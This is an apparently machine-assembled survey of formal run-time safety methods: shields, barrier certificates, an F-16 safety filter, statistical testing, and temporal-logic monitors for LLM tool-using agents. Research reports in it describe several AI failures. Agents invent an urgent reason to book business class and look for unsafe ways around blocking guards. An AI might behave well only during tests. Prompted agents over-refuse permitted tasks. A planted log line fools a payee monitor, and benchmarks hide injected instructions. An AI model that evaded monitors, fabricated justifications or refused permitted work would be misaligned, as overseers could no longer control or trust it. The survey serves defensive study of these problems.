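In aviation, this kind of supervision is called run-time assurance. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the example of a system that rolls an aircraft's wings level and pulls it up when it predicts a collision with the ground. They note that such systems can supervise both human pilots and complex flight controllers, but that switching completely to a backup manoeuvre is disruptive.

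### Taking the safe actions from a proof

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents justified speculative control, a method that takes the safe actions from a machine-checked proof. An engineer first models the possible actions and the physics in a logic for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks a proof that no sequence of allowed actions leads to a violation. A second tool turns the model into two tests that run during learning. The controller test checks whether the proof covers an action, and the model test checks whether the last movement agreed with the modeled physics.

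Their example is a car that follows another. Let r be the gap between them and c the speed at which it is closing. The follower can slow its approach at a rate A or speed it up at a rate B, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. It may speed up only if

r − cT − BT²/2 − (c + BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0

The two terms after r are the distance the gap shrinks before the next decision, and the last term is the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. With A = 2 m/s², B = 1 m/s², T = 0.1 seconds and c = 2 m/s, the gap must be at least 1.31 metres. Unlike the continuous barrier inequality, this condition accounts for the time between decisions. The proof treats A, B and T as symbols, so it covers all positive values.

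While the model test passes, the agent chooses only among actions that pass the controller test. In simulation, Fulton and Platzer trained one agent this way and another with ordinary Q-learning, then ran both policies from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Outcome | With the proof's restrictions | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
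| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

With the proof, the agent no longer crashed, but it followed steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting states. It had not learned to avoid excessive braking, which is safe in this model.

When the model test fails, the agent may take any action, since the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. In a second experiment, the simulator changed the gap by 2 units with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for. The restricted agent then crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for ordinary Q-learning. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, however, that the method, like shields, guarantees nothing once the model's assumptions fail. A real vehicle would again need a fallback such as braking.

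The five approaches compare as follows:

| Method | What engineers must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shield on a grid of cells | A model that gives the outcomes for every cell | The number of cells grows exponentially |
| Control barrier function | The equations of motion and a suitable h | Finding an h that respects the limits of brakes and motors |
| Model-predictive shielding | An accurate simulator and a backup policy | Errors in the simulator, and a backup that interrupts the task |
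| Simplex | A verified controller and a switching rule | A late or abrupt switch |
| Justified speculative control | A machine-checked proof | No protection after the model test fails |

### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tested a safety filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024 and published the results in 2026. Their model of the aircraft has eight variables, too many for a fine grid, so they used a backup manoeuvre. The filter repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn and takes h as the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

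command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

λ rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β sets how gradually control passes between the two. The formula does not require the slope of h, which is slow to calculate for a model with many variables.

During five flights, a pilot tried to break the limits. The tests covered an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary in the air that the aircraft was not to cross, and combinations of these. The team reports success in all 14 tests. In the altitude test, the pilot always kept partial control.

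The tests also required acceleration to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, a limit the aircraft exceeded by fractions of a g. The team had limited the commanded acceleration and assumed that the actual acceleration would follow without overshooting, but the real actuators were more complicated than the model. The aircraft would therefore have violated a strict requirement that acceleration never exceed 4 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest a tighter limit on the command or a better actuator model.

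Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently as control alternated between the pilot and the filter. The filter also began to intervene rather far above the lower limit. A larger β would delay the intervention but make it more abrupt.

These flights tested the filter with a human pilot, not a learned policy. The theorem behind the filter covers commands from either source. But a learned policy might change its commands faster than a pilot, so the team would have to test whether the simplified actuator model is still good enough.

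### Several agents

When several robots share a space, one central shield can coordinate all of them. If two carts meet at a narrow aisle, the shield can send one through and hold the other back. But its model has to contain every combination of the carts' positions, so the model grows exponentially with the number of carts, as the earlier game did with the number of water tanks.

Separate shields are much smaller, but each must allow for anything that robots outside its control might do, so both carts might wait at the aisle forever. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a similar problem with shields that each protect one area. A robot at the border gets stuck because its shield cannot tell whether the next area has room.

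Their solution is to merge shields when robots come close to one another and split them when the robots move apart. Each shield checks only the next few steps, so the program can recompute it during operation. If all the robots gather in one place, however, the shields merge into a central one with all its drawbacks. When the program also has to learn the model of the environment, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Könighofer and colleagues add that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

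### Checking a finished policy against a model

A filter makes the whole system safe but does not show whether the policy is safe by itself. Engineers need to know whether it is if they want to run the policy without a filter or find out how often it would rely on one.

Engineers can use model checking if the model is finite. A fixed policy removes the choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has known probabilities for the next one. If the requirement depends on the past, the engineers first add the automaton state to the model's state, as in training. The policy can be a neural network, because the model-checking program only has to run it once in each state to record its choice.

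Suppose the trained delivery cart takes the short route from a junction with probability 0.2 and collides there with probability 0.05. Otherwise it takes the long route, finds it blocked with probability 0.1, and returns to the junction to choose again. Let x be the probability of a collision before delivery. Then

x = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 × x

so x = 0.01/0.92, or about 1.09%. Without the blocked route, the figure would be exactly 1%, so the cart would meet a limit of 1% that it now slightly exceeds. A model checker solves one such equation for every state. For a requirement that allows no risk, it searches every possible run and either confirms the requirement or, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, produces a run that breaks it.

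Policies that use camera images or continuous measurements have too many states for this. Reachability analysis instead starts with a region of states, calculates a region containing every command the policy could give there, and uses it to calculate a region containing every possible next state. If none of the state regions includes a forbidden state, the policy is safe in the model. But each calculated region is slightly too large, and Bastani warns that these errors compound quickly for nonlinear dynamics, so the check can fail even for a safe policy.

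### Training a certificate with the policy

Instead of following the regions step by step, an engineer can look for a barrier certificate. This is a function h for one fixed policy that meets three conditions:

- h ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Under the policy's own commands, ḣ ≥ −αh in every state where h ≥ 0.

A control barrier function requires only that some suitable command exist, so it can protect any policy. A certificate instead proves that this policy already chooses suitable commands. When h is hard to find by hand, a neural network can represent it, and engineers can train this network together with the policy:

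1. The program samples states and adds up how far each condition is from being met.
2. It adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce this total.
3. A verifier searches the entire range of states for a point where a condition fails.
4. If it finds one, the program adds the point to the training data and continues. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe in the model.

Step 3 is essential because a network can meet the conditions at a million sampled states and fail between two of them. One way to cover the states in between is to bound how fast a condition can change. Suppose moving each variable by up to 0.005 changes the difference between the two sides of the condition by at most 0.05. If the condition holds with a margin of more than 0.05 at grid points spaced 0.01 apart, it also holds everywhere between them. This takes about 100 points for one variable ranging from 0 to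 1 but about 10¹⁶ for eight such variables, so verifiers have to use the structure of the network to rule out violations across large regions at once.

A policy may still be safe if the search for a certificate fails, since another certificate might have worked. Any certificate that is found applies only to the verified weights and the assumed dynamics.

### Counting clean runs

Statistical testing needs no equations and works with any policy, including one that uses camera images. Suppose the true violation rate is p per run. The probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

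(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 runs pass without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. One violation would raise that bound to about 0.16%. The 14 successful F-16 tests, treated as independent runs under equal conditions, rule out only rates above 19%, so most of the evidence for that filter comes from its theorem and from how well the model matched the flights.

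Like the earlier bound for 10,000 clean trips, this one applies only to the tested conditions. Suppose a cart collides on 2% of trips over wet floors and never on dry floors, and 5% of all trips are wet. Its overall collision rate is 0.1%, but 3,000 dry trips would produce no collisions. Engineers can sample test conditions at random in the proportions they expect in use, or run enough tests in each important condition separately. Simulated runs support a claim about the simulator, and the racing drone's simulator predicted its real crash rate poorly.

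Repeated runs must also be independent, because a thousand simulations with the same starting state and the same random numbers provide no more evidence than one.

Choosing a policy by its test results weakens the evidence too. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a violation. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team should therefore choose a policy first and then test it on new runs, restarting the count if its weights change.

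Random tests find rare failures inefficiently. Falsification searches for them directly, for example by adjusting a pedestrian's speed and starting point to minimize the car's safety margin. One violation proves that the policy can fail. But engineers cannot count the other runs toward the 3/n bound, because the search did not choose them at random.

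## Temporal rules for agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools. The model writes the name of a function, such as "issue refund", with its arguments, and a surrounding program runs the function and returns the result. The language model is the policy, each tool call is an action, and the log of calls and results is the run. A rule about the order of calls can therefore be written as an ordinary temporal formula.

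### One rule and five calls

Take a shop's rule "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund". Let *refund* be true when the agent issues a refund and *verified* when an identity check succeeds. A first attempt might be (not refund) U verified. But U requires its right-hand side to happen, so a conversation about opening hours would break the rule. The correct formula also allows runs without a refund:

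((not refund) U verified) or G(not refund)

Its automaton has three states:

| State | Identity check succeeds | Refund | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | go to *verified* | go to *violated* | stay |
| verified | stay | stay | stay |
| violated | stay | stay | stay |

A monitor tries each proposed call on the automaton before the tool runs. Here it supervises five calls:

| Proposed call | Outcome | State afterwards |
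|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 17 | Belongs to customer 8 | unverified |
| 2. Refund order 17 | Blocked | unverified |
| 3. Check identity by email | No match | unverified |
| 4. Check identity by name and postcode | Customer 8 | verified |
| 5. Refund order 17 | Paid | verified |

The blocked call does not count as a refund, because no money moved. Without the monitor, call 2 would have put the automaton in *violated* permanently, despite the later identity check. Call 3 shows why *verified* must depend on the result of a check and not merely on the agent having made one.

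After call 4, the automaton would also allow a refund on order 18, which belongs to another customer. To prevent this, the engineer needs a separate copy of the automaton for each customer, or a logic with variables.

The monitor does not have to look ahead to enforce this rule, because the agent can always withhold a refund. Combinations of rules can require the monitor to look ahead. Suppose an airline's agent must refund every booking it cancels and must never refund a basic fare. Cancelling a basic fare breaks neither rule at that moment, but afterwards the agent cannot satisfy both.

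### Four places to put the check

The simplest design tests each call just before it runs. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. A condition can depend on earlier calls, but an engineer has to hand-code the search through them.

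In a test that instructed the agent to write risky code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. Most of the others did not contain the requested flaw. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule took a few milliseconds.

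Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, also check calls before they run, but they write the rules in LTLf and track them with automata. Each contract in their ContrAgent system pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, much as GR(1) does. If the policy service sends invalid authorisation data, ContrAgent attributes the fault to the environment. The monitor blocks events that break a guarantee and events that permanently break an assumption, so a failed assumption does not leave the agent unrestricted.

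They tested it on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks were permitted and others forbidden:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting worked worse as procedures grew. When procedures had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks because it refused too often. With a weaker agent, prompting prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. The contracts came from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test did not involve interpreting an ambiguous manual.

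A third design acts while the model is still writing the call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer to earlier results and to the shop's database. Its rule for viewing an order requires an earlier successful identity check by the customer who owns that order. The program works in five steps:

1. It reads the part of the call that the model has written so far.
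2. It looks up any data that the rules mention.
3. A solver determines whether the log, extended by this call, can still be completed without breaking a rule.
4. If it cannot, the program backs up and has the model choose again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.
5. After a set number of failures, it returns an error instead of a call.

Step 3 would catch the cancelled basic fare. ContrAgent would allow the cancellation if the two rules were separate contracts, because it checks each contract separately while the agent runs. When a commercial model does not expose its next-word probabilities, Agent-C has the model generate a whole new call.

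Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant log stays compliant after any call Agent-C returns, provided that no other process changes the data in the meantime. The 100% compliance in their tests therefore follows from the design, and the effect on task success is more informative. On retail tasks, Agent-C raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 76.5% to 80.5%, and that of the open model Qwen3-32B from 25.5% to 53.3%. A task counts as a success only if the agent also follows the rules, so preventing violations can raise the score. Agent-C also increased the time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

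*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice on what the agent should do next. Language models first translate a company manual into LTL formulas and limits on the arguments of calls. A program then turns the LTL formulas into a game and marks each call as unsafe, as progress toward an unfinished duty, or as neither. This method adapts the gentle shield that nudged a robot back to its charger.

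In one example, an agent books business trips. It must check the distance before booking, and it may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seats are left. Without a shield, agents often made up an urgent reason or never booked anything. When the shield, MENTOR, blocks a call, it returns the rule and suggests a permitted call. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unmet, up to a limit on the number of calls. With open models, MENTOR can instead adjust the next-word probabilities, setting a word's probability to zero if the word can lead only to unsafe calls and raising it if the word leads to progress.

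MENTOR's tests count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. On banking tasks, the shield with written advice raised the share of tasks passed from 37% to 80% for Qwen3 and from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1. On another set of tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a shield, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each of these three scores has a standard error of seven points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec is uncertain.

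| Design | Where it acts | Benchmark and agent | Violations, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before each call | SafeAgentBench, household agent | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Agent-C | While the model writes the call | τ-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% of tasks → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| ContrAgent | Before each call, using the whole log | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% of forbidden tasks → 2% | 91% → 90% |
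| MENTOR | Before each call or during writing, with advice | AgentOrca banking, Qwen3 | No separate figure | 37% → 80% (all five attempts) |

The rows use different tasks, agents and definitions, so they do not rank the designs.

Blocking can also ruin an agent's work. Dantas and colleagues describe a "verifier tax" in one study of tool-using agents. The guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents looked for ways around it and found other unsafe ones. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without any unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings in the field as very low. Agent-C and ContrAgent give the agent a reason when they reject a call, and MENTOR also suggests the next call, which may explain their better results. Anand and colleagues saw agents under the other guards keep repeating the same blocked call.

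Ordinary success scores can hide rule violations. Xiao and colleagues replayed logs from a customer-service benchmark that grades only the final state of the database. In 97 to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs, the agent sent the user a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbids. Even if that rule is ignored, the agent succeeded in all four attempts with no violation on only 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

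### What the log has to contain

If the shop's log left out the results of identity checks, the automaton would stay in *unverified* and the monitor would block every refund. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found this problem in the logs that researchers use to test defences. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic with variables and time limits. Their five general rules required approval before risky kinds of action, such as deleting data or moving money.

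The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks and 29% of harmless runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails and web pages. The logs contained no approvals, so the temporal part of each rule had no effect and a list of risky actions would have given the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the logic can express.

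Better parsing would not help with AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, where policy requires the agent to ask for approval, 52.5% of runs contain an approval before a change to the data. But those logs have no attack labels, so they cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

When the logs were detailed enough, a more specific rule worked better. Kekatos and colleagues flagged only bank transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier in the account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%.

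An attacker can exploit such a rule by writing into the log. One planted line, formatted like an account record, made the monitor accept the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The team then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. This stopped all the tested forgeries without reducing detection or adding false alarms, although an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still bypass the rule.

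One paper proposes recording twelve fields for every call. None of the three benchmarks it examines records the time, an approval number, the session, the state before and after the call, or how far to trust the source.

### What is harder than in a grid world

A shield for a grid world starts from a model that lists every possible result of every move. Nobody has such a model of a company's customers, its software and the internet. MENTOR's game covers the agent's calls and a few labels for their results, but not what happens to the customer afterwards. These systems can enforce "no refund before an identity check" but not "never cause a customer a loss", unless someone expresses the loss as a pattern of calls.

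Actions are also open-ended. A grid-world agent chooses among a handful of moves, whereas a tool call may contain any text, including a whole program. A condition that matches only the usual delete command will miss a script that deletes files in another way. Some harm involves no tool call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% made no malicious call. Some of these, for example, only distracted the agent or changed its written reply.

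Results on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent logs labelled safe or unsafe, show how much the choice of rules matters. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught 24% of the unsafe logs. ContrAgent caught 87% with contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks. An engineer who does not know the risks in advance should expect a rate closer to 24%.

Finally, another language model may have to evaluate the propositions. MENTOR uses one to classify whether a request is urgent or what a tool's written answer means. If this model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a task needs 20 such evaluations, the chance that all are right is about 82%. The formula then has the same weakness as the braking rule with a faulty pedestrian detector. Small open models performed poorly at this until the team trained one on labels from a stronger model.

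Software agents are easier to protect than physical ones in one respect. A shield can usually hold a refund for a few seconds without causing harm, but a cart on a wet floor keeps moving after the shield intervenes.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to supply the missing model and extend the whole approach to very capable AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors. The proposal has three components:

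- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. "Safety" here has its everyday meaning and can include liveness.
- A verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

These correspond to a shield's abstraction, its formula and the search for a winning region. The certificate can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

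The case for the proposal starts from the limits of testing. A thousand runs without a failure are evidence only about similar conditions, and a powerful system may itself change those conditions. Adversaries also search for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

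Verification also removes the need to trust the AI. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, describes a gatekeeper that accepts a solution from the AI only if a proof shows that it meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is hard, so the gatekeeper can be simple even if the AI is too complicated to analyse. This answers the objection that nobody can verify a huge neural network, since the gatekeeper never examines the network.

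The harder objection is that nobody can write the world model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model can include the bound that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value, just as the water tank's abstraction gave only a range for the inflow. The guarantee holds as long as the real value stays within the range.

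Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, doubts that such models can be both sound and useful outside closed, well-understood domains. A model loose enough to cover everything people might do could rule out nearly every action, just as overly wide intervals ruled out every shield in the slippery version of *Pac-Man*. Another critic asked how anyone would model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI will not manipulate people, and what share of useful work AI could do if it were limited to verifiable tasks. Nobody in the discussion under Ammann's post gave a worked answer to either question.

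In Omohundro's example of DNA synthesis, a gatekeeper does not have to predict which sequences are dangerous if a biosafety board supplies a list of permitted ones. This narrower specification makes the proof manageable, but only because people have already made the difficult judgement about which sequences to permit. Similarly, for refunds, a company decides what counts as proof of identity.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because every guarantee in this field depends on a model. It makes sense to compare that model with observations and switch to a backup when the two don't match, as Ammann proposes.

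The complaint that the proposal is "vaporware" was somewhat persuasive in early 2025, when the proposal's defenders replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the proposal's largest test. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

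ARIA has cancelled the part of *Safeguarded AI* that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to the programme's funding page. The programme continues under Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and its programme page names cybersecurity as the area where it will now demonstrate the tools. Cybersecurity suits the method because software has exact rules that a model can capture. Better proof tools strengthen the verifier, but they do not determine what a world model must include or what counts as harm. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives language-model agents a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.
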